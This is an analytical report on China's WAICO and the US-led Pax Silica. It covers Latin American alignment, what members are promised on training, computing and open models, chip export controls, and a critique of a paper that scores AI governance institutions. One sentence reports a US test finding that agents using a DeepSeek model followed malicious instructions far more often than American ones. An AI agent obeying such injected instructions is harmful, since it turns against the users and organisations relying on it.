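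American companies are also deeply involved in Brazil. Microsoft and Amazon announced large data center investments there in 2024, and a US government lender approved about $465 million in 2025 for the country's main rare earth mine. Relations between the two governments have been much worse. President Trump put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods in 2025, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and later exempted some of them. Brazil joined WAICO despite this pressure, which may have made a Chinese partnership more attractive.

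Some of the Brazilian press presented the signature as a choice between the powers. Correio do Brasil's headline, *Brasil rejeita 'Pax Silica', e integra governança global de IA* (2026), says Brazil is rejecting Pax Silica, and IstoÉ's *Governança IA Brasil* (2026) describes a counterpoint to it. Neither an invitation to Brazil nor an official refusal appears to be public. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls the decision a hedge, which better fits Brazil's mix of Chinese agreements and American investment.

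The main Brazilian argument for joining is digital sovereignty, meaning control over the country's own data and computing. León (2026), in *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA*, a report for the public news agency Agência Brasil, connects this to open-source models, which any company can adapt. León overstates the role of open source by describing it as the means by which WAICO will govern AI. The government's own list includes it as only one kind of research cooperation.

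### Venezuela and the smaller signatories

Venezuela's signature is the most surprising in the region. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. Her government then opened the oil industry further to American companies. According to American news reports in January, the Trump administration also wanted her to cut economic ties with China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Venezuela signed the Shanghai agreement in July alongside China, Russia and Cuba. Iran signed two weeks later.

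Reports of the ceremony do not name Venezuela's signatory or explain why the country signed. Caracas still owes China billions of dollars, so a free gesture of goodwill had some value. Perhaps Washington did not object because it cared more about oil, or perhaps it noticed too late. The signature is good evidence that the United States was not policing WAICO membership in July, even where it had unusual leverage, but much weaker evidence that Venezuela will be able to ratify.

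Cuba had little to lose in its relations with Washington, which has kept an embargo on the island for more than sixty years and threatened in January 2026 to put tariffs on countries that sold Cuba oil. Nicaragua has had a free trade agreement with China since 2024, but the United States is still its largest export market. Dominica has recognized Beijing since 2004 and has received Chinese aid for roads, schools and a hospital. It has no chips or minerals for Pax Silica to organize, and a country its size could benefit significantly from a few training places.

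### The states that joined Pax Silica

Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama joined Pax Silica at the June summit. *Argentina, Chile Join US AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China* (Silva, 2026) presented them together as the group's expansion into the region. The four countries differ a good deal in what they can offer.

Argentina joined Pax Silica as a supplier of minerals and energy, according to Canal-AR's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica*. Its motives were also political. Idiart (2026) reports in *EE.UU. destacó la alianza estratégica con la Argentina* that Helberg praised a "great convergence of values" between the two administrations. President Javier Milei had turned down membership of BRICS soon after taking office in December 2023, and the US Treasury supported Argentina's currency in 2025. There is no sign that Washington had to pressure him over AI.

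Costa Rica wants to keep a place in chipmaking. *País se une a iniciativa para fortalecer desarrollo de tecnologías* (Murillo, 2026) describes its accession to Pax Silica in terms of semiconductors, AI and innovation. Intel, long the country's best-known foreign investor, had said in 2025 that it would move its Costa Rican assembly and testing work to Vietnam and Malaysia, apparently for cost reasons. Both countries later signed the Shanghai agreement.

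Panama also presented its accession as support for semiconductors and AI in La Estrella de Panamá's *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Its main asset, however, is the canal. The National (2026) reported that Helberg announced Pax Pass, a system for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. The United States is to provide $50 million in aid for it, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Better cargo tracking could speed up trade and help American officials find chips bound for buyers barred from having them.

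Paraguay followed on 23 October, offering hydropower and critical minerals, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026). Its foreign minister, Rubén Ramírez Lezcano, signed in Washington with Helberg, as Telecompaper's *Paraguay joins US scheme to boost AI supply chain* reports. Paraguay had no real choice between the two groups, because it is the only South American state that recognizes Taiwan and Beijing was therefore never likely to invite it to Shanghai.

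The most searching argument about the value of Pax Silica membership comes from Chile, whose ambassador in Washington signed on 26 June. Chile also joined the AI Opportunity statement. *Conscious Dependence* (Amigo, 2026), written for the Chilean think tank AthenaLab, had argued for joining because Chile supplied the minerals for AI without assured access to the best models. But when the US Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models on 12 June, it made no exception for Pax Silica members, and wide access returned only on 1 July.

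The suspension began two weeks before Chile signed and was still in force that day, although Amigo places it just after the group's expansion. This timing makes Chile's decision look less naive, since its government could see that membership brought no guarantee and presumably wanted to join anyway. Amigo recommends that Chile ask Pax Silica for advance notice of suspensions and negotiate firmer terms directly with Washington. He also wants Chile to test Chinese open-weight models against strict security and data standards, without ruling them out in advance.

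### Mexico and the states in neither group

Mexico is the largest Latin American state outside both groups. Its factories assemble many of the servers used in American data centers, so it contributes more to the AI supply chain than most members do. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a defense of the initiative, Bean lists the absence of Mexico and Canada among the criticisms of it, along with its being non-binding and unfocused. Neither government seems to have explained its absence. Mexico already has a trade agreement with the United States and Canada, and the review of that agreement, which began in 2026, matters far more to Mexico than a declaration.

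Colombia, Peru, Bolivia, Ecuador and Uruguay have not publicly joined either group. Some of them may have signed the AI Opportunity statement, which has about ten more signatories than the declaration had in June, but the published text does not list them. Washington may also be using the statement to court states that are not ready for Pax Silica. The simplest explanation for why a small foreign ministry would stay out of both groups is that neither had offered enough to justify the effort of joining.

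### Whether a state can belong to both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June (Brussels Report, 2026), three weeks before it signed the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement in Shanghai, and neither group is known to have asked it to leave.

The texts also allow a government to join both. The Pax Silica Declaration has no clause on membership of other bodies, and Chinese officials have told potential members that WAICO will not affect their work with third parties. The two cover different subjects, so a government could sell copper to American allies under Pax Silica and send civil servants on courses in Shanghai under WAICO.

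That separation is harder to maintain in specific cases. Members of both would have to decide whether a Chinese-built data center counts as "trusted", and whether a joint WAICO research project could use American chips that Washington controls. The AI Opportunity statement is even harder to reconcile with WAICO. Under the statement, governments hope to export their AI technology together, while WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, many of which would be Chinese. The statement also favors light regulation, which WAICO's published aims neither require nor exclude. Dual membership is still possible, but a government would face many awkward discussions.

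The main obstacle is the State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives", which it has apparently never sent. If Washington applied that rule, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Paraguay could not sign in Shanghai without risking their places in Pax Silica. The draft is hard to reconcile with Helberg's description of Pax Silica in June as "very flexible" and a "two-way street", which Prokerala reported.

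### Pressure to align

The strongest argument that the United States is forcing governments in the region to align with it rests on its actions outside Pax Silica. Panama announced in February 2025 that it would leave China's Belt and Road, weeks after Trump threatened to take back the canal. In February 2026 Washington revoked the visas of three Chilean officials over a proposed submarine cable to Hong Kong. Four months later Chile signed a declaration that calls for trusted fiber-optic cables. Chile had a new and more pro-American government by then, so the revocations may have had little to do with its decision to sign, but other governments in the region will have noticed them.

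Data centers could increase the pressure. In 2025, OpenAI and an Argentine energy company announced plans for a project in Patagonia worth up to $25 billion. Such a project needs advanced American chips, which Washington can refuse to license, so a government that wants one has good reason to avoid alarming American officials. Washington has less leverage over mines, because they already exist and China is often the largest customer for their output.

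The working groups agreed on in November could matter more than the original declaration. If they produce common rules on investment or on who may supply networks, members would have to turn down some Chinese offers. They have published no such rules so far.

### Room to hedge

Trade makes it hard for Latin America to divide cleanly between the two groups. China buys more than a third of Chile's exports and over a quarter of Brazil's. Chinese companies own or part-own several of Argentina's lithium mines, and one holds about a fifth of SQM, Chile's largest lithium producer. Joining Pax Silica changed none of this, and a member that wanted to stop selling to China would first need new refineries elsewhere. *Argentina joins the Pax Silica alliance* (Pollio, 2026) places Argentina's accession within the security competition between Washington and Beijing, but most Argentine exporters still have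 to deal with both.

The suspension of Anthropic's models also gave governments a reason to keep a second supplier. A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight Chinese model can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, though it may get no updates and has to check the model's security itself.

On present evidence, hedging describes the region better than forced alignment. The two lists do not overlap, but half the region's people live in countries on neither list, and the governments that chose a side still trade and make technology deals with the other side. This could change quickly if the State Department sent its letter or began refusing chip licenses to WAICO signatories.

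People in Chile and Brazil have drawn rather similar lessons from their countries' opposite memberships. Amigo argues that Chile need not choose definitively between the United States and China, and should set its own terms while it still can. In *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, told Xinhua that Brazil should have a closer alliance with China but "develop our own strategy". He also complained that Brazil's universities and government lack their own computing infrastructure and spend their money supporting large foreign technology companies instead. Until Brazil builds its own, its researchers will have to rent computing power, and WAICO has not said it will provide any.

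## What members are promised

Brazil's shortage of computing power is part of the "AI divide", the gap between countries that can build AI or use it well and countries that can do neither. WAICO aims to bridge this divide, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the host's summary of the July meeting. China has made developing countries many offers for the same purpose. Few of these offers include a figure, and those that do are China's own programs, open to countries that did not sign the agreement.

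### The AI divide in figures

Computing power is the most unequally distributed part. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of it is in the United States and China. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that University of Oxford researchers had found specialized AI data centers in only 32 countries.

Skilled people also cluster in a few places. MacroPolo, an American think tank, looked at researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 42% of the top researchers worked in the United States and 28% in China. Those figures are old and cover only elite researchers. A farm ministry that wants an app for spotting crop disease needs ordinary engineers, and there seems to be no reliable worldwide count of them.

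Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, estimates that only about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages have enough digital text to train a model. This estimate seems high, since Wikipedia exists in only about 340 languages.

Besides sanctions, price and lack of internet access also limit who can use AI models. A typical subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is more than a third of Mozambique's annual output per person, although free versions exist. Only about 23% of people in low-income countries were online in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

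These shortages make each other worse. Chuor Porchourng, a researcher at the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology, told a forum in Shanghai in July that the main bottlenecks were missing infrastructure, cultural bias in training data and the difficulty of producing good local content quickly, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). A free model alone would not solve any of these problems.

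### Capacity building, aid and sales

Suppose a hospital in Zambia wants AI to help read chest X-rays. If China gives it a server, that is aid, and if a Chinese company sells it a yearly subscription, even at a discount, that is a sale. If WAICO's members agree on how to measure the software's error rate, they are making rules. Capacity building would mean teaching Zambian engineers to adapt a model to local patients, test it, and keep it running after the trainers leave.

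Real projects mix these, and donors tend to call all of them capacity building. Yao's stricter standard is that cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, connecting to a platform or short-term training. It should also develop local computing, data management, models for neglected languages and tools for safety testing, without creating a new technological dependence. The standard comes from a Fudan University center that the national and Shanghai authorities support, so it seems fair to judge China's offers by it.

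The Shanghai Municipal Government reported 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of intended purchases at the July conference, 25% more than the year before. These were not contracts, and many of the buyers were presumably Chinese. At the same event China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, launched a project to invest more than 25 billion yuan in computing infrastructure in Shanghai. China published no comparable figure for computing in developing countries.

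### What is on offer

| Offer | Amount and date | Whose offer it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI courses and seminars | 5,000 places over five years from July 2026 | China's, for developing countries in general |
| AI application centers | With six regional groupings, over the same five years | China's |
| MAZU weather warnings | 30 countries, over the same five years | China's |
| Open-weight models | No number or end date | Chinese companies', with government encouragement |
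| Low-cost computing | No amount or date | China's, in its July 2026 action plan |
| Joint laboratories | 100 by 2028, in all sciences | China's, under a Belt and Road pledge of 2023 |
| Common technical standards | No deadline | China's action plan; probably also WAICO |
| Training, joint research, matching suppliers with users | No amount or date | WAICO's own planned work |
| A fund for training and computing | Unconfirmed | WAICO's, according to one Chinese institute |

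The training places are the firmest offer, but a small one. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so an even split would give each about 37 places over five years. If China reserved them all for WAICO's other 36 named founding members, each would get about 139. In 2024, China promised African countries 60,000 training places of all kinds over three years.

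China can easily deliver 5,000 places, but it is less clear how many will be new. China had already started more AI courses for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries earlier in 2026, according to a Fudan researcher's June article (World Internet Conference, 2026). Xi did not explain whether such courses would count towards the total or how long they would last. A two-week seminar can help an official choose software, but it would fall short of Yao's test because it does not train an engineer.

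China could also deliver the weather system and the application centers, partly because they extend existing work. China Daily (2026) describes two projects that predate WAICO, an AI translation center for Southeast Asian languages and a 5,300-hectare farming project in Mozambique that combines drones with BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Xi did not explain what an application center would contain, so almost any office with a few demonstrations could satisfy the pledge.

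On the day of Xi's speech, China's National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued the eight-part AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. The full Chinese text, which Yicai published, offers developing countries affordable computing services and help adapting open models to local needs. It also proposes shared collections of text in many languages, common skills certificates, and the exchange of information on cyber threats. These measures go well beyond short courses and would meet much of Yao's test. But the plan has no budget or deadlines and does not assign the tasks to any agency.

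The plan also does not mention WAICO, although Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". That is a reasonable guess, since the commission is also helping to set up the organization and the tasks overlap heavily. Who runs the program would still matter to members. If WAICO ran it, Ethiopia or Laos would have some say over which projects came first, whereas China alone decides what its own ministries pay for.

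One Chinese source, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, lists a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure among WAICO's functions, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. No official account of the agreement mentions such a fund. The China Policy summary also dates the White House's AI Action Plan to July 2026, a year late, so its report of the fund needs confirmation.

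The chair's statement calls for cooperation that fits "the real needs of developing countries" and for governments to recognize each other's standards, but it adds no amounts. Officials were no more specific by November, when Guo Jiakun mentioned no project in his remarks on China's approval of the agreement, as 曹 and 孙 reported them.

### Computing power and the chip controls

Low-cost computing would probably help members more than anything else in the action plan, but it is also the hardest item to deliver. The plan calls it 普惠, which the official English version translates as "inclusive". The Chinese term suggests something cheap and widely available, as in "inclusive finance", where borrowers still pay interest. Members should therefore probably expect discounted rather than free computing.

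China is short of the chips itself. In the July 2025 speech that proposed the organization, Premier Li Qiang offered to share Chinese experience and products with other countries, but also named a shortage of chips as an obstacle to AI development. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Yao notes that the Trump administration relaxed limits on Nvidia's H200 chip after lobbying by American companies, and could tighten them again. Chinese companies, mainly Huawei, make their own AI chips, but in smaller numbers, and they are generally less powerful.

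Chinese AI companies partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. The export rules mostly did not apply because the chips never entered the country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this route. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

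The rule limits what China can share in two ways. Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips abroad will want more of the chips at home, leaving fewer for anyone else. The rule also complicates an obvious plan for WAICO, in which a Chinese cloud company would rent Nvidia chips in a country such as Malaysia and serve other members from there. Because the cloud company would be a Chinese customer, the data center might well need a US license. Kazakhstan can presumably keep using its Nvidia chips for its own universities, as long as no large Chinese customer shares the machines.

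China could send its own chips instead, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might break American export rules. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national project would use 3,000 Ascend processors. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, so a government that builds on Chinese hardware may not want to advertise it. Yao's report presents Skyvast, the company behind the project, as a success that runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips.

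The remaining option is remote access to computers inside China. This needs no chip exports, but users' data would have to leave their country, which some national laws restrict. A modest scheme looks feasible, since a thousand good chips would be a tiny fraction of China's total and probably more than most of WAICO's African members have now. China is much less likely to supply computing on the scale that national AI programs need while its own companies are short of it. For comparison, Brazil plans to spend 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) on AI over four years, according to Yao.

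### Why models are easier to supply

Once a company has trained an open-weight model, copying the files costs almost nothing, and a download in Lusaka does not reduce what is available to a user in Shanghai. US chip controls do not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. Computing power, however, is limited, because each answer takes chip time that nobody else can use.

The user still needs a machine to run the model on. A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of parameters (the values it learned in training) multiplied by the space each one takes. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 671 gigabytes, which is more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte data center chips can hold. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters needs about four gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. It is much weaker but may be enough for translating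 forms or sorting patients' messages.

In July, Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry, said China would provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). But private companies make most of these models, and the chair's statement supports open source while respecting "the independent choices of enterprises". A company could therefore stop publishing its models without contradicting the statement.

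Some companies may do so because rising training costs give them more reason to charge for access and because stronger models are more dangerous to release, as Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argued in DigiChina's forum. The limits on foreign access that Beijing was considering in August would also reduce the supply, and chip controls could slow it. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

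Members can count on the models they have already downloaded, but they can be much less sure of getting the next generation free.

### Depending on Chinese or American technology

Almost all members will depend on foreign AI for years, so their practical choice is mostly between suppliers. A country's risk depends on whether it uses a foreign model, a foreign cloud service or foreign standards.

Models are the easiest to replace. A ministry that runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines can keep its data at home, adapt the model to a local language and switch to a rival later with moderate effort. Yao describes one example, Malaysia's ZUM AI Lab, which adapts open models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The best American models are stronger, but most are available only through their makers' services, which Washington can suspend, as it briefly did in June. Google, Meta and OpenAI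 have all published open-weight models, though generally weaker ones, so Schaefer goes a little too far in referring to an absence of cheap, open American alternatives.

Chinese models pose quality and security risks. They often avoid or distort subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which matters more for teaching history than for forecasting crops. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing center reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. The US government has an interest in that result because it wants other countries to buy American AI, and the models have changed since then. A hospital or a bank should still run its own tests before relying on any of these models.

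Cloud services make a country more dependent on its supplier, because the supplier holds the data and controls the machines. A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a company would find it harder to fight such a demand in a Chinese court than in an American one. A customer of either country's cloud could also lose the service in a political dispute. The US has so far used its power to cut off service more openly, but it also supplies more of the world's cloud computing, so the comparison is weak evidence of what China would do in the same position.

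Leaving a supplier gets harder as a country buys more from it. DFRLab (2026), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how adopting Chinese technology at one layer makes the adjacent layers more attractive, because the parts work together. A government that buys Huawei servers will find it easier to add Huawei's cloud software, and its engineers will learn those tools. Nvidia has benefited from the same effect for years, since much of the world's AI software is written for its chips. A country can make leaving easier by keeping its data in formats that other systems can read and by insisting on the right to move it, but those terms are easier to get before signing a contract.

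Standards are slower to change than either, because laws, contracts and training courses come to rely on them. If WAICO's members adopted a common test for medical AI that closely followed Chinese practice, Chinese suppliers would pass it at little extra cost and others would have to adapt. American companies already have a similar advantage wherever their technical practices have become the norm. A seat in WAICO would let a small country object to a draft standard, but only if it could send someone who understood it.

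Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, of Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University in Senegal, told the Shanghai forum that strengthening developing countries' ability to negotiate should be a priority. Some of Xi's 5,000 training places could be used for this, though China may have a conflict of interest in teaching countries to bargain with suppliers, since it is a major supplier itself.

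## How its design compares with fourteen other AI institutions

WAICO's design is unusual in combining an offer to developing countries with a claim to admit any state, whatever its politics. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how unusual that combination is. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They scored fifteen cases including WAICO, so they compared it with fourteen others.

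They concluded that no existing multilateral body combines three features of WAICO's design: membership open to every sovereign state, no values test, and an agenda centered on development. A values test is a rule that admits only states committed to stated political values, such as democracy and human rights.

### How the authors scored the cases

To qualify, an arrangement had to be international or transnational, contain at least one explicit commitment on governing AI, and be among the most prominent of its kind. The comparison was meant to include examples from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies such as the UN, regional strategies of the Global South, and Chinese-led efforts. It was not meant to be exhaustive, since an earlier inventory lists more than a hundred AI governance institutions. Several of the cases are not institutions. The EU AI Act is a law, and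 the BRICS statement is a document a few pages long.

Each case has an entry type. The methods section defines four: values-gated, capability-gated, regional and universal-open. The results use a fifth, "club", for the BRICS statement and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A separate breadth score runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body.

The score for formal machinery runs from 0 to 5. An institution earns one point each for having a published charter, a permanent staff, a budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

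For political orientation, the authors gave each case 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven families of principles, then combined five of them:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive result means a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative one means it leans towards rights and safety. A separate score, from 0 to 2, measures emphasis on closing the global AI divide.

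| Case | Entry type | Orientation | Breadth | AI divide (0–2) | Formal machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Universal-open | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | Universal-open | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Universal-open | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
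| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Universal-open | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Values-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD AI principles | Capability-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Values-gated | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
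| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values-gated | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Values-gated | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The table supports part of the authors' argument well. Six of the seven other cases get the top mark for closing the AI divide, while none of the eight Western and like-minded cases does.

The comparison gives less support to the claim that WAICO's design is unique. The UN's Dialogue and Panel and UNESCO's recommendation are also open to all states, so they have no values test either, and they get the same top mark for development. They therefore already combine all three features. WAICO differs from them in how little its founding statements emphasize rights and safety. The paper acknowledges that the universal bodies pair development with human rights, but it presents WAICO's position mainly as a matter of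 openness and development, which makes that position sound more novel than it is.

They also considered whether they had left out bodies that would fill WAICO's place, such as the International Telecommunication Union, the G20 and the development banks. They answered that these are technical agencies within the UN framework, not general-purpose bodies for governing AI. They expected all of them to fall near the center of the scale but did not score any. Their description fits the telecommunication union, but the G20 and most development banks are not UN agencies.

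### Recomputing a score

The printed results give only the total for each case. The EU AI Act's is the one total that leaves no doubt about its parts, because −2.0 is the lowest score possible:

- sovereignty 0 + development 0 + openness 0 = 0
- rights 1 + safety 1 = 2
- orientation = 0 − 2 = −2.0

Even this score involves judgment. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its duties, so a coder could have given it half a point for openness and scored it −1.5.

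Many combinations of scores could produce WAICO's +2.0, but rights and safety can have earned at most one point between them, since the other three principles add up to three at most. China's 2025 Action Plan, one of the documents behind the score, names safety and controllability among its six goals. If safety earned its full point, rights must have earned nothing.

The formula is also skewed towards positive scores. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so the possible range is −2 to +3. A text that stressed all five equally and fully would score +1.0, which is UNESCO's score. A balanced document would therefore appear to lean towards sovereignty and development.

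Small choices like these matter because the gaps between scores are small. On the paper's map, the corner for bodies that are both universal and oriented towards sovereignty and development contains only WAICO and China's 2023 Initiative. The Initiative is inside that corner with +1.5 and UNESCO is outside it with +1.0, a difference of half a point, which is the smallest step a coder can take on one principle.

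The normal safeguard is to have several people score the same documents separately and then check how often they agree. Guey and colleagues did not do this, and they name it as the next step. They also concede that they chose the two axes in advance from theory, so a different pair could produce a different map. For example, a map based on whether an institution can restrain AI companies would put WAICO close to the UN Dialogue, because neither has the power to do so.

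### What changes with the signed agreement

WAICO's score was based on promises, while several of the institutions it was compared with are negotiated legal texts. WAICO now has an agreement and a list of members, so its formal score should rise.

| Item | Position in early December 2026 | Strict score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charter | Signed, but the text is hard to find | 0 | 1 |
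| Secretariat | None announced | 0 | 0 |
| Budget | None announced | 0 | 0 |
| Voting rules | In the agreement, but not described publicly | 0 | 1 |
| Defined membership | 38 founding members, 37 of them named | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 |

Two is the fairest score for WAICO. Its charter clearly exists, since China's legislature has approved it and Russia's government has accepted it, even if outsiders struggle to read it. Its voting rules should not earn a point yet, because nobody can describe them. A score of two would move WAICO from the bottom of the table, where it was tied with two declarations, to the level of the African Union's strategy and the Bletchley summit. A head office with staff, a budget and published rules would bring it to five, above the Global Partnership on AI and level with the EU AI Act. The scale measures how an institution is set up, not what it achieves, so WAICO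 could reach five without having trained any engineers.

Orientation is harder to recode because the result depends on which account of the agreement the coder uses. The original coding rule was to read each body's founding statement of purpose. The closest public equivalent for WAICO is the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which mentions international cooperation and safety but neither sovereignty nor the needs of poor countries. The longer accounts, from Xinhua and RCC, add sovereign equality, capacity building and open source.

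| Principle | Official summary only | With the longer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | 0 | 1 |
| Development | 0 | 1 |
| Openness | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rights | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 1 |
| Orientation | 0.0 | +2.0 |

A different reader could move most of these entries by half a point, for instance by giving "people-centered" some credit for rights. The organization comes out level with the UN when scored from a description of two or three sentences, but matches the paper's +2.0 when scored from the longer accounts. The longer accounts are probably the better guide to the treaty, because the short description leaves out most of its contents, so +2.0 is a reasonable but imprecise score.

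The breadth score stays at 1.00 if it measures who may join, but it would be about 0.20 if it measured who has joined, since the 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's 193. The paper gives no formula, and its other scores do not follow membership numbers closely. For example, the Bletchley declaration, which 28 countries and the EU supported, got 0.60.

### Testing the predictions about members

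The paper made three predictions so that others could check its interpretation once WAICO took shape. It predicted that the members would be mostly developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, that there would be no political condition for joining, and that there would be little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI.

The prediction about developing countries has held. None of the 37 named signatories belongs to the OECD, and only Brunei, Oman and Russia were high-income countries in the World Bank's 2025 classification. But the prediction was a safe one, because China had presented the organization from the start as one for the Global South, and the paper mentions that the regional spread of the invited countries had already been reported.

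"Largely absent" also needs some qualification. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and China supported the Bletchley declaration in 2023.

(For the eight later signatories, Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the same states as Fudan University's list but different people for three of them: Mohammed Riza for Brunei, Omer Eisa Ahmed for Sudan and Suleiman Haji Suleiman for Tanzania. The ministry is the better authority.)

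### Whether there is a values test

No public account of the agreement mentions a political condition for membership. One seems unlikely, because any meaningful commitment to democracy would have excluded some of the signatories. The signatories include electoral democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, the one-party states of China, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam, the monarchies of Oman and Brunei, and Myanmar, whose army seized power in 2021.

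The prediction has therefore almost certainly held, although only the treaty's article on admission can settle it. The UN Charter limits membership to "peace-loving" states that accept its obligations, and during the early Cold War rival powers blocked each other's candidates for years. Even without a values test, a body can refuse applicants if existing members vote on them. If WAICO's members decide admissions by consensus, China could block any applicant.

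None of WAICO's 37 named signatories recognizes Taiwan. The treaty would not need a clause excluding states that do, because China is unlikely to invite governments with which it has no diplomatic relations. "Open to any sovereign state" is therefore best understood as open to any state that recognizes Beijing, a group that includes more than 90% of the UN's members.

Western-led bodies also apply values tests less neatly than the paper's categories suggest. The Global Partnership on AI, which is committed to democratic values, is the clearest case. The preamble to the Council of Europe's convention refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values. The preamble cannot bar a state from joining, but outside states generally need an invitation that the existing parties have unanimously approved.

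The table, by contrast, classes the EU as only "regional", although its treaties admit only states that respect democracy and human rights. Egypt, which is not a democracy, was still able to adhere to the OECD's AI principles in 2021. These cases weaken the paper's claim that the bodies that screen for values are also the ones that emphasize rights and safety. The EU AI Act has the lowest orientation score of all, but the paper codes it as having no values test.

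### The overlap with the Global Partnership on AI

Three of WAICO's founding members, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, also belong to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). All three signed in Shanghai on 16 July, and none of the eight later signatories appears among GPAI's members. The number could be higher, because the 38th founding member China counts is unnamed and other signatories may have joined GPAI recently. Some lists also show Malaysia as invited but not yet approved.

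Older GPAI member lists are out of date. GPAI had 29 members in 2022, but it combined with the OECD's own AI work in mid-2024, as GPAI's *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. This change brought in the rest of the OECD and raised the number of member countries to 44.

Three of the 37 signatories (8%) are GPAI members, which most people would call little overlap. If 37 countries had signed the Shanghai agreement at random, about eight of them would have been GPAI members. This prediction therefore also held on the paper's terms.

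Their explanation for the small overlap is weaker. They expected it because states would join opposing sides. But 38 of GPAI's 44 member countries are in the OECD, and no OECD country signed. The other six at the time of the merger were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Three of them signed the Shanghai agreement, and Singapore was still considering its invitation in September. Fewer than a quarter of the roughly 150 UN members in neither GPAI nor the OECD signed.

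There is no sign that a commitment to GPAI's democratic values kept a developing country out of WAICO, though six countries are too few to prove much. The split is between OECD members and other countries. OECD members are mostly rich and mostly American allies, and either fact could explain their absence from WAICO even if GPAI's values played no part.

All three predictions held, but they would also have held if the paper's explanation of why WAICO exists were wrong. A Chinese-led organization that offered training to poor countries would probably have attracted mostly the same members regardless of what it said about values. A harder test would be whether states that fail a Western values test join WAICO at a higher rate than similar states that pass. The paper's preferred interpretation of WAICO, as a caucus in which developing countries agree on common positions, will also need evidence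 of what members do together.

### Whether it is the first of its kind

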